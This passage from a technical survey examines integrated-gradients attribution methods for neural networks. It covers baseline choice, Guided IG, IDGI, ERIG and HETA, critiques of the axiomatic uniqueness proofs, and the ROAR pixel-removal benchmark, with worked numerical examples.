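Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that the near-zero output condition is a mistake. Their main example is DETR, an object detector that outputs class scores and the coordinates of a box around each object. DETR produces boxes even for a black image, so the image, the class score and the coordinates cannot all be zero. In their view, people kept the rule because they mostly applied IG to classifiers, where the softmax makes it relatively easy to find a baseline with a probability near zero.

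They would choose the baseline from the input alone, and read the scores as an explanation of the difference between two outputs. Suppose the right edge of a box is at 0.5 for the black image and at 0.8 for a photograph. The scores then add up to 0.3, and they explain why the edge moved by that amount, not why it is at 0.8. Any image can serve as the baseline, including another photograph if the user wants to know how the differences between the two pictures changed the output.

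This reading also resolves the argument about shifted inputs, since 6 and 9 are both correct, each for a different baseline. It helps less with choosing a baseline. Cui and Fan prefer black for ordinary use because they think people implicitly describe a picture relative to black, and they treat the difference from black as equivalent to the picture itself. With a black baseline, however, a crow's black feathers get zero attribution even though they are part of the picture.

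Their argument also applies to baselines inside a network. ODAM, a method for explaining object detectors, multiplies the features in an intermediate layer by their gradients. Cui and Fan point out that this is IG with a single step and an all-zero feature map as the baseline. Nobody can say which image, if any, would produce that feature map, or therefore what ODAM compares the photograph with. Cui and Fan instead pass a baseline image through the lower layers and use the resulting features as the baseline.

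Their proposal for judging attributions is weaker. They want to replace the usual tests with the attribution error, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output. This is the completeness check from 2017, and a method that assigned the entire change to one corner pixel would pass it with zero error. They find small errors at every layer of DETR and conclude that all layers explain the output equally well. But the error only measures whether the scores add up to the right total, so it can't show how well a layer explains the output.

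### Noise along the straight path

IG's maps often have bright specks far from the object, even with a well-chosen baseline. IG adds up the network's gradients at images along a path from the baseline to the photograph. These images are dim copies of the photograph if the baseline is black, or blends of the photograph and noise if the baseline is noise. The network's training data contained few such images, so its gradients there can be erratic.

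Kapishnikov and colleagues found that, for one image, the output hardly changed along the path from α = 0.3 onward, although the gradient stayed large. This can happen when the effects of different pixels cancel. Suppose two pixels each rise from 0 to 1, and from α = 0.3 onward the gradient is (5, −5). The output stays flat over that stretch, but the stretch adds 3.5 to one pixel's score and −3.5 to the other's. Kapishnikov and colleagues also found that gradients at different points on the path tended to be correlated, so these contributions accumulate instead of averaging out.

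Large opposing scores are not always noise, however. The function $5(x_1-x_2)$ has the gradient (5, −5) everywhere, and scores of 5 and −5 correctly describe two features that cancel. Changing the path would not alter these scores, because when a function is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score is the same for every path. A new path can only redistribute the part of the output that comes from interactions between features.

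### Guided IG

Guided IG lets the network influence the route. Ideally, it would take the path with the smallest total of absolute contributions,

$$\sum_i\int_0^1\left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\right|d\alpha$$

Finding that path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Kapishnikov and colleagues use a greedy approximation:

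1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final value, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only these pixels towards their values in the photograph, and add each one's gradient times its movement to its score.
4. Compute the gradient at the new point and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

Moving the low-gradient features first removes their scores, whether those scores are noise or a real share of an interaction. Take $F=x_1+x_1x_2$ with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), where the output is 2. The gradient at the baseline is (1,0), so $x_2$ moves first. The output stays at 0 during this move because $x_1$ is still 0, so $x_2$ scores 0. Then $x_1$ moves with a slope of 2 and gets the full score of 2. Guided IG therefore gives (2, 0), while ordinary IG gives (1.5, 0.5). Guided IG gives $x_2$ no credit even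 though setting it back to 0 would halve the output.

Guided IG satisfies completeness, both sensitivity axioms and implementation invariance, and Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it preserves symmetry. They leave additivity for further study, but the same function, $x_1 + x_1x_2$, is a counterexample. The scores for $x_1$ alone are (1, 0), and those for $x_1x_2$ must be (1/2, 1/2) by symmetry. These add up to (1.5, 0.5), but the scores for the whole function are (2, 0). Linearity fails because adding another function changes the gradients that determine the path.

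In one test, Kapishnikov and colleagues used paths that run from an image through two random points and back to the same image. Each pixel ends where it began, so they argue that its correct score is zero. Over 10,000 such loops on 200 ImageNet images, Guided IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times lower than IG's, depending on the network. This is good evidence that Guided IG accumulates less attribution along the path, as intended, but the test cannot show whether the remaining attribution is on the right pixels.

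On ImageNet with Inception and a black baseline, the AUC was 0.655 for IG and 0.712 for Guided IG. Grad-CAM reached 0.761, and IG averaged over noisy copies of the image reached 0.773, so the paper's claim to outperform related methods "in nearly every experiment" overstates how well Guided IG does on its own. Guided IG scored highest, at 0.829, when combined with XRAI, a method that pools scores over segments of the image.

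On the retinal images, the AUC fell from 0.833 for IG to 0.619 for Guided IG, below the edge detector. Kapishnikov and colleagues had anticipated that an unconstrained path might stray too far from realistic images, so they proposed anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through. With 20 anchors, the AUC on the retinal images was 0.863. Without anchors, Guided IG runs the network on images in which some pixels are at full strength and others are still black. Sundararajan and colleagues had criticized the Shapley-Shubik method for using this kind of mixture.

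Choosing pixels by rank also makes the method sensitive to rounding errors. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, noticed stark visual differences between Guided IG maps computed on a GPU and on a CPU. The two computations differ only in tiny rounding errors, but these can change which pixels fall into the lowest 10%, and every later step depends on that choice.

### IDGI

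Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which Yang, Wang and Bilgic introduced in 2023, keeps the path and changes how each step distributes credit. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start of a step and $d$ the change in output over the step. IG gives feature $i$ the product of $g_i$ and the feature's movement. IDGI gives it

$$d\,\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}$$

IDGI is based on the argument that, to a first approximation, only movement along the gradient changes the output. Movement at right angles to the gradient adds scores that sum to zero, which IDGI treats as noise.

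Take $F=2x_1-x_2$, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). The gradient is (2,−1) and the output rises by 1. IG's scores of (2, −1) split into two parts:

$$(2,\,-1)=(0.8,\,0.2)+(1.2,\,-1.2)$$

IDGI keeps the first part, which comes from movement along the gradient, and discards the second, which comes from movement at right angles to it. In this model, the discarded part includes the negative contribution of $x_2$. IDGI gives $x_2$ a positive score because every feature in a step takes the sign of the output change, so like GBP it can hide negative influence. IDGI also loses IG's linearity. Applied separately to $2x_1$ and $-x_2$, it gives (2, 0) and (0, −1), which sum to IG's attributions for the full model rather than IDGI's.

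IDGI no longer multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, so a black pixel can receive a nonzero score against a black baseline. But this means IDGI can attribute part of the change in output to features that did not change. For $F=x_1+x_2$, with baseline (0,1) and input (1,1), IG gives (1, 0) and IDGI gives (1/2, 1/2), although $x_2$ is the same in both. Such a score cannot explain the difference between the input and the baseline in the way that Cui and Fan propose.

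Singhi and Kumari tried to reproduce the results for IDGI. The published code contained the algorithm but not the full evaluation, so they wrote the rest. They applied IDGI to IG, Guided IG and Blur IG, which starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. They tested ten ImageNet networks on correctly classified images only, between 33,000 and 39,000 for each network. For the main measures, they revealed pixels in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the network recovered its confidence or accuracy. The results mostly matched the original claim that IDGI improves the methods it is applied to.

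IDGI assumes that moving a distance of $|d|/\|g\|$ along the gradient reaches a point with the same output as the next point on the path. Singhi and Kumari also show that this assumption relies on a first-order Taylor approximation, which is accurate only for short moves. With few steps, $d$ is large and the approximation is poor. They varied the number of steps from 8 to 128 and confirmed that IDGI is more sensitive to this number than the underlying method is.

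This matters more for IDGI than for IG, because users can't detect too few steps with the usual check that the scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. The shares in each step add up to 1, so IDGI's scores always pass that check, even with a single step.

### Entropy-Regularized IG

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, address a related complaint, that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its map drastically while the prediction stays the same. Their method, ERIG, also divides each step's change in output among the features. It chooses the most even division that still gives enough weight to features with large squared gradients. This leads to the shares

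$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how even the shares are. A small τ gives nearly everything to the steepest features, and a very large τ gives every feature an equal share. Myana and colleagues use τ = 3 for most networks.

The example now has a third feature that the model ignores. The function is still $2x_1-x_2$, and all three features go from 0 to 1.

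| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ (ignored by the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Guided IG | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| IDGI | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Every row sums to 1, so all four methods satisfy completeness here. But an exponential is never zero, so ERIG gives credit to a feature the model does not use, and in a photograph it gives some credit to every pixel the network ignores. ERIG therefore violates sensitivity (b), the dummy axiom, which IG, Guided IG and IDGI all satisfy in this example.

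In return, ERIG has a stability theorem. When the input changes slightly, the map changes because the output changes at a different rate along the new path and because the new gradients alter each feature's share. The bound on the first effect does not depend on the temperature τ, but the bound on the second is proportional to $1/(2\tau)$, so a higher temperature limits how far erratic gradients can disturb the map. As τ grows without limit, however, each of the $N$ features receives $(F(x)-F(x'))/N$. That map is smooth and stable, but a viewer can learn nothing about the features from it. Myana and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and warn that stability and low noise do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

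They tested ERIG on eleven networks, using ImageNet and a collection of pet photographs. They report that ERIG improved localization by 24% and stability 47-fold on average over the next-best method, and that it was up to four orders of magnitude more stable than IG. On tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores, ERIG was about level with the strongest competitor, with an average lead of 0.44% on ImageNet.

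The stability figures need the most care because two of the three measures record the absolute change in the scores, which makes any method with small scores look stable. The third, relative input stability, divides the proportional change in the map by the proportional change in the input. With ResNet101, ERIG beats IG by a factor of about 8,000 on the first absolute measure and about 28 on the relative one. A factor of 28 is still large, but part of it may come from the equal share that every pixel receives, which adds to the map's magnitude without responding to erratic gradients. On the pet photographs with a vision transformer, ERIG had the worst relative stability of all six methods, at 26.0 against IG's 10.2.

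The best method differs across the other measures. With ResNet101, IDGI raised the score for recovering the network's confidence from IG's 0.395 to 0.492, just ahead of ERIG's 0.489. But its overlap with hand-drawn object outlines was only 0.021, compared with 0.078 for IG and 0.162 for ERIG. Guided IG had less overlap than ordinary IG on all six ImageNet networks, although Kapishnikov and colleagues had found that it located objects better. The difference between the measures can explain this, because AUC uses only the ranking of the pixels, while the overlap score depends on how many pixels exceed a series of fixed thresholds, which lowers the score of maps with a few very bright pixels.

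Myana and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies each share by the sign of the gradient. In the three-feature example, this makes the score of $x_2$ negative and that of $x_3$ zero, which is an improvement, but the scores sum to less than 0.4 instead of 1. With the signed version, overlap with objects rose on every ImageNet network, from 0.162 to 0.251 with ResNet101. The signed version did worse on stability and on every test that adds or removes pixels.

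None of these changes removes the need to choose a baseline. Myana and colleagues tested ERIG with twelve baselines on two networks. Plain colours gave results close to those of the black baseline on localization and the pixel tests. Gaussian noise cut the overlap from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02 but barely changed it on ResNet101. On EVA-02, noise also slightly raised the score for recovering confidence, from 0.591 to 0.612, so someone using only that test would have preferred noise even though it moved most of the attribution off the object.

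### A flat path

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that IG can miss an influential feature. Their method, HETA, is for language models that predict one token, or piece of text, at a time. It scores each earlier token by combining the attention linking it to the prediction, the second derivatives of the prediction (the Hessian), and the change in the predicted probabilities when the token is masked.

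Their counterexample to IG is

$$F(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$$

with baseline (−1,−1) and input (0,0). Everywhere on the straight line the sum inside the ReLU is negative, so the output and the gradient are both zero, and IG gives (0, 0). But at (2.1, 0) the output is 0.1, so the features plainly can affect it. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that IG under-attributes importance in flat regions.

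The calculation is right, but zero scores are also correct relative to this baseline, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input and there is no change to explain. Completeness requires the scores to sum to zero. It would still allow opposing scores, as with $5(x_1-x_2)$, whose output is also constant along the diagonal. But the two features here are interchangeable and have equal values, so symmetry requires equal scores, and both must be zero. Any method that satisfies these two axioms gives the same scores as IG here.

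With a different baseline, IG can explain why the output is not higher. The output is 4 at the baseline (3,3), and the slope with respect to each feature is 1 for the first two thirds of the path to the input (0,0) and 0 afterwards. IG gives each feature −3 × 2/3 = −2, and these add up to the fall of 4. Pramanik and colleagues note that IG depends on the baseline and would succeed if the path crossed the kink. They want to know whether the output would respond if a feature moved further, beyond the input. IG does not address that question from any baseline, because it only examines points between the baseline and the input.

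Second derivatives do not answer it either in this example, because the function is flat in every direction around (0,0) and its Hessian is also zero. Masking a feature by setting it to zero changes nothing, since both features are already zero. The two terms that HETA adds to attention would therefore give no credit to either feature. Pramanik and colleagues extend the objection to smooth functions such as $\log(1+e^z)$, whose gradient is tiny but not zero when $z$ is very negative. But if $s$ is the slope of that function, its second derivative is $s(1-s)$, which is always smaller than $s$, so the curvature fades together with the gradient. At $z=-2$, the second derivative is 0.105 and the slope is 0.119.

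A language model's output can stay flat along the whole path only if the baseline and the real text give the target token the same log-probability. If the real text raises that log-probability by 5 over the baseline, IG's scores must total 5, and the rise must occur somewhere along the path. IG may still assign the scores to the wrong tokens, but not because the whole path is flat.

IG scored poorly in some of the paper's experiments. One measure of faithfulness is how far the model's predictions shift when tokens are perturbed according to their attribution scores. On a test of long-range dependencies with Llama-3.1-70B, IG scored 0.13, compared with 9.9 for HETA and 1.55 for ReAgent, which does not use gradients. With the smaller GPT-J, IG scored 1.87, slightly above ReAgent's 1.68 but well below HETA's 10.3. These comparisons evaluate only the final attributions, so they cannot show that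 flat paths caused the low scores.

Another comparison, by Pramanik and colleagues, is weak evidence against IG because the scale of its scores is unexplained. They joined a passage from a story to a passage that answers a science question, and subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the answering passage. IG scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, which would mean that it favoured the irrelevant story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10. But the paper defines this measure with attributions that sum to 1, and HETA's are never negative, so its score should not exceed 1.

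## Whether the axioms single out integrated gradients, since 2020

Guided IG abandons the straight path, and IDGI divides the credit along it differently. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues gave a two-step argument that the axioms rule out such changes, but neither step holds as stated. The first step was that completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance allow only path methods, and the second was that symmetry then allows only the straight path. Other researchers have since rebuilt the argument, but their versions need extra axioms, some of which a reasonable person could reject.

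### Paths that turn back

Sundararajan and colleagues meant monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, but their formal definition requires only a smooth curve from baseline to input. In 2022, Lundstrom and colleagues went through the argument and pointed out that "smooth" can't be literal either, since one of the example paths in the 2017 paper has a corner. They also read "path methods" as including averages of path methods, because averaging preserves the axioms in question.

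The missing word "monotone" matters for the claim that completeness implies sensitivity (a), under which a feature that alone changed the output can't score zero. Let $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,0). Only $x_1$ changes, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Now take a detour through (0,−1) and (1,−1):

| Stretch of the path | Slope in the moving feature | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
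|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (0,−1) | $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| (0,−1) to (1,−1) | $1 + x_2 = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| (1,−1) to (1,0) | $x_1 = 1$ | 0 | 1 |

The scores are (0, 1). They add up to the rise in output, so completeness holds, but all the credit goes to $x_2$, which did not change. The straight line and every other monotone path give (1, 0), because $x_2$ starts and ends at 0 and a monotone path must keep it there.

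The same gap undermines the broader claim that only path methods satisfy the axioms. That claim relies on Friedman's cost-sharing theorem about monotone paths. Friedman considered only cost functions that are zero at zero demand, have continuous slopes and never fall as demand rises, and he allowed only methods whose shares are never negative. A network's output can be nonzero when the input is zero, change slope abruptly at a ReLU, and fall as a pixel gets brighter.

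Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample uses the function $x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). A path that detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives the scores (1, −1). Every monotone path gives (0, 0), so no average of monotone paths can reproduce those scores. Friedman's setting excludes the detour because it produces a negative share of a cost that never falls. But explanations of a network can't exclude negative scores, since completeness requires them whenever the output falls. The detour therefore satisfies all four axioms, and the 2017 claim is false, at least if "path methods" means monotone ones.

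Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is at least an average of path methods of some kind. Even if so, this would constrain the scores very little. For the function $x_1x_2$, a path from (0,0) to (1,1) can circle the unit square clockwise $n$ times before following the diagonal. Each lap adds 1 to the score of $x_1$ and subtracts 1 from the score of $x_2$, so the scores are $(n+\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12-n)$. After 1,000 laps, they are 1,000.5 and −999.5, although the output rises by only 1.

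Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such methods by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity (NDP). It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls on any monotone path from baseline to input. NDP has the same role as the requirement of non-negative shares in Friedman's theorem. It rules out the detour with the scores (1, −1) because $x_1x_2$ stays at 0 along the only monotone path.

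Adding NDP makes the theorem hold again, so a method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and NDP exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof adds a steep linear function to the network's function so that the sum never decreases, as Friedman's theorem requires. For example, $x_1x_2 - 3x_1$ falls as $x_1$ rises within the unit square, but adding $3x_1$ gives $x_1x_2$, which never falls there. Friedman's theorem applies to $x_1x_2$ and to $3x_1$ separately, and by linearity, subtracting the scores for $3x_1$ from those for $x_1x_2$ gives the scores for the original function. This works directly for functions with continuous derivatives. Lundstrom and colleagues extend it to networks with ReLU and max functions, as long as the scores exist and almost none of the paths run along a kink. For these methods, completeness also implies sensitivity (a), since a monotone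 path can't change a feature whose value is the same at both ends.

Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, deliberately departs from the restriction by allowing paths that turn back, and notes that the restored theorem does not always cover the resulting attributions. *Interpretability*, an undated forum post defending IG, repeats the uncorrected claim that only path methods satisfy the axioms.

### What symmetry requires of a path

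Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, re-examined completeness and symmetry. The 2017 paper derives completeness for continuous functions that have a gradient almost everywhere. These conditions are not enough, even with a single feature. Cantor's staircase function rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so IG would give the feature 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas instead require the function to have a gradient at almost every point of the path and to be Lipschitz, meaning that the average slope between any two points stays below a fixed limit. Standard ReLU networks are Lipschitz on a bounded set of inputs.

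Their result on symmetry concerns two features that start at the same value and end at the same value. A strictly monotone path gives them equal scores for every function that is symmetric in them if and only if it keeps them equal the whole way. This is the part of the 2017 theorem that survives. (The test function in the 2017 proof has no consistent value where one feature lies below the chosen stretch and the other above it. The replacement in Lerma and Lucas's proof has an unintended jump, but that is easy to mend.)

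If the features differ at either end, the symmetry axiom makes no demand at all, so the path may curve. Lerma and Lucas construct such paths, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler family:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i-x'_i)^2}$$

Features that change by the same amount move together here, so symmetry holds. But for $x_1x_2$ from (0,0) to (1, 0.5), $x_2$ rises faster than $x_1$ at first, and the scores are (0.4, 0.1), while IG gives (0.25, 0.25).

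Suppose a method for two features combines this freedom with the laps around the square. It uses the straight line if only one feature changes or if the two features equal each other at both ends. Otherwise, it first circles the unit square 100 times. This method satisfies every axiom on the 2017 list, including sensitivity (a) and symmetry preservation, but gives (100.25, −99.75) in the example where IG gives (0.25, 0.25). The 2017 axioms therefore put no limit on the size of the scores.

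Lerma and Lucas still consider the straight line the simplest path that works, and did not see their result as a reason to give it up. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried to restore uniqueness with a stronger symmetry axiom, under which swapping two features' values in both the input and the baseline must swap their scores. This axiom was still too weak to guarantee uniqueness, because a path can leave the straight line only for one input and its mirror image.

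Adding affine scale invariance makes the axioms single out integrated gradients. This condition requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's unit or zero point changes, provided that the model, input and baseline all change together. For example, a temperature feature should get the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Shifting and rescaling each feature can turn any explanation into one with baseline (0,…,0) and input (1,…,1). All features then have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input, so symmetry applies to every pair and forces the path between the two points to be a straight line.

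The results that single out IG as the only path method that preserves symmetry for every function concern paths chosen without looking at the function. A path that adapts to the function can treat its symmetric features alike and still curve elsewhere, but the method then loses linearity, as the earlier example with Guided IG showed. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) can therefore repeat the uniqueness claim and still argue that its own curved paths preserve symmetry. These paths are geodesics, the shortest routes in a geometry that depends on the model. Kapishnikov and colleagues had proved symmetry for Guided IG in a similar way, by showing that interchangeable features start equal and move at equal rates. The geodesic argument also requires the shortest route to be unique. If a steep region blocks the diagonal, two mirror-image detours may be equally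 short, and neither keeps the features equal.

### Many methods from one Shapley value

Sundararajan himself had moved away from the original uniqueness claim before these critiques. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) wrote in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that infinitely many methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom (sensitivity (b)) and symmetry in the continuous setting. Any weighted average of IG and Shapley-Shubik is an example.

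Their main target was the Shapley value, which many people defend as the unique fair division. Like Shapley-Shubik, it adds features in every possible order, but a model needs some value for the features not yet added, and the uniqueness theorem does not determine which. One popular choice is to average the output over the data points that agree with the input on the features added so far. Suppose a model outputs $y^2$ and ignores $x$. Nearly all the data points $(x,y)$ are (1,1) or (1,2), in equal numbers, and a single rare one is (5,5). The average output is about 2.5, and the output at (5,5) is 25. Either feature's value identifies the rare point, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole difference of 22.5. On average, $x$ gets 11.25, although the model never uses it.

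The same thing happened with a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten features. The model used only three of them, but this version of the Shapley value gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Baseline Shapley, which takes the missing values from a baseline and generalizes Shapley-Shubik, gave all seven a score of zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi also explain how IG itself extends the Shapley value. Divide each feature's change into $m$ small steps, put all the steps in random order and average. For $x_1x_2^2$ from (0,0) to (1,1), this gives $x_1$ a score of

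$$\frac{2m+1}{6m}$$

With $m=1$, this is 1/2, the Baseline Shapley score. With $m=10$ it is 0.35, and as $m$ grows it approaches IG's score of 1/3, because paths that take very small steps in random order stay close to the diagonal.

The two methods share linearity, the dummy axiom, affine scale invariance and symmetry. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, one further axiom then decides between them. Demand monotonicity, the rule that a user who asks for more never pays less, selects Baseline Shapley over IG, which violates it. Proportionality selects IG: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (5,1), IG gives (180, 36), a ratio of 5 to 1, and Baseline Shapley gives (170, 46). They thought IG's answer a bit more principled here. (In another comparison, they give Baseline Shapley's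 scores for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (5,1) as 2.5 and −1.5. By their own definition, each feature gets 1/2.)

Their proof repeats the mistake of 2017. It splits any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems and then applies cost-sharing theorems, which assume that shares are never negative. Lundstrom and colleagues refute this reduction with a method for one feature that scores it $F(x')-F(x)$, the change in output with the wrong sign. That is simply IG times −1. It satisfies every axiom Sundararajan and Najmi list for IG, because completeness is missing from the list. (They regarded completeness as part of the problem itself.)

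A flawed proof can still have a true conclusion, and this one very nearly does. Put completeness on the list, and take a zero baseline and the input (1,1). For $(x_1+x_2)^3$, the output is 8 and proportionality gives (4, 4). For $(2x_1+x_2)^3$, the output is 27, and the scores must be (18, 9), since rescaling $x_1$ turns this into the cube of a plain sum at (2,1). Now expand both cubes. By linearity and the dummy axiom, the scores $P$ of $x_1^2x_2$ and $Q$ of $x_1x_2^2$ must satisfy

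$$P+Q=(1,1),\qquad 12P+6Q=(10,8)$$

The only solution is $P=(2/3,1/3)$ and $Q=(1/3,2/3)$, which are IG's scores. This derivation assumes nothing about signs. Every polynomial is a combination of powers of such sums, so the axioms determine the scores for all polynomial models without NDP. A further assumption is needed only to extend the result from polynomials to other functions. The 2017 claim about path methods is a different case because its counterexample uses $x_1x_2$, which is itself a polynomial.

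### Four ways to single out IG

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn collected what can be proved into four characterizations in a 2023 preprint, published as a journal article in 2025. They distinguish two classes of function. The first contains analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point, and covers networks with smooth activations such as softplus. The second, wider class also allows ReLUs, and with them max-pooling and leaky ReLUs.

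| What singles out IG | Among which methods | Other axioms | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance | Those that use one monotone path | None | Yes |
| Proportionality | All attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, NDP | Yes |
| Symmetric monotonicity | All attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, dummy | Yes, with NDP or a reworded axiom |
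| A fixed way to divide products of powers | All attribution methods | Continuity under Taylor approximation | No |

The characterization by symmetry has to assume a single path because Shapley-Shubik, which averages over many paths, also satisfies both axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the assumption by the amount of computation that many paths require. That is a good practical reason to prefer IG, but it does not make Shapley-Shubik's scores wrong.

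Symmetric monotonicity requires that if $F$ never rises more steeply in one feature than $G$ does in another, the first feature's score in $F$ per unit of change is no higher than the second's in $G$. It also requires an unchanged feature to score zero. For $F=x_1x_2^2$ and $G=x_2^3/3$, going from (0,0) to (1,1), the slope of $F$ in $x_1$ and the slope of $G$ in $x_2$ are both $x_2^2$, so these two features must get equal scores. $G$ depends only on $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets the full 1/3 there. Therefore $x_1$ must get 1/3 in $F$, as it does under IG. Shapley-Shubik gives it 1/2, which violates the axiom. The proof applies this kind of argument to all products of powers, then approximates other analytic functions by polynomials.

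The last characterization uses how a method divides credit for products of powers of the inputs. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a zero baseline, IG gives 100/101 of the output to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$, in proportion to the exponents. If a method divides every such product this way, and its scores for a function are the limit of its scores for the function's Taylor approximations, it must be IG. A ReLU has no Taylor series at its kink, so this proof does not extend to ReLU networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that as each ReLU is replaced with an ever closer softplus curve, IG's scores for the smoothed network approach its scores for the original.

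Every "yes" in the table, and the softplus result, depends on almost none of the straight line lying on kinks. This condition can easily fail in practice. When a max-pooling unit covers a flat white area, the filter responses it compares are equal along the whole path from a black baseline, so the partial derivatives may not exist anywhere on the path. Sarpong and Commey state the axioms for IG assuming that the function is differentiable on the line, and handle kinks by the usual convention of substituting subgradients, which are slopes that fit the function at a kink. But this convention can violate the axioms. In the earlier example with $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at (1,1), the program credited only $x_2$. If it computed the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$, it would credit only $x_1$. These scores violate both symmetry and implementation invariance. Replacing the ReLU with softplus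 gives (1/2, 1/2) in both cases.

### Uniqueness and usefulness

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists. Cost-sharing theorists have shown that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property, and the same may be true of attribution methods for neural networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn present the less common axioms as a guide to when IG is preferable. They concede that proportionality seems more sensible for dividing the returns on a joint investment than for explaining a model.

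Under the rule for products, $x_1$ gets 100/101 of the credit for $x_1^{100}x_2$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this fair because the product contains $x_1$ a hundred times, and Shapley-Shubik's equal split seems naive to them. But setting either feature to zero makes the whole output zero, so someone who wants to know which features are necessary for the output has good reason to prefer the equal split. A uniqueness theorem cannot settle this disagreement, because each side would reject the other's axiom.

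The axioms also don't make the scores stable, because stability depends on the network as well as on the attribution method. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1), although the output is 1 in both cases. Lundstrom and colleagues show that IG scores can jump like this in networks with ReLU or max functions. If no slope exceeds $M$, the gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$, and a feature has range $r$, that feature's score can't jump, because it changes at a rate of at most $M + rL/2$ as the input moves.

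All these theorems also take the baseline as given, and some newer work takes the path as given too. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that for any given suitable smooth path, its axioms allow only one way to share credit along it, the integral that every path method uses. For the straight path, this gives IG. The paper then chooses a different path, based on optimal transport, the theory of moving one probability distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, but its uniqueness theorem allows either path.

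## Tests against a known answer, 2019–2026

A method can satisfy completeness or pass the parameter randomization test and still score the wrong pixels, as the corner-pixel and scrambled-map examples showed. To check a map, researchers therefore need a reference answer that does not come from the method itself. They have obtained one by removing high-scoring pixels and measuring the damage to the network's predictions, by building networks whose workings they know, and by replacing activations inside a network to see what changes.

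### Removing pixels, with and without retraining

Removal tests are based on the reasonable expectation that a network should do worse without the pixels it relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues had objected that the version by Samek and colleagues does not separate the importance of the pixels from the damage done by unnatural images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this confusion can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from lost information.

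Their benchmark, published at a conference in 2019, is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a ResNet-50 and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of each image's pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
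4. Compare the accuracy with that for a random ranking and for a Sobel filter, which is an edge detector.

If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as the top-ranked pixels are removed. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks on ImageNet.

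| Ranking | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| IG | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| GBP | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| GBP, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 15.53% | 62.42% |

The gradient, IG and GBP generally did worse than a random ranking on the removal test. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every threshold on every dataset, but their figures show GBP slightly ahead of random when 10% of the pixels were removed (on Birdsnap, for example, accuracy was 58.47% against 60.11%, and lower is better).

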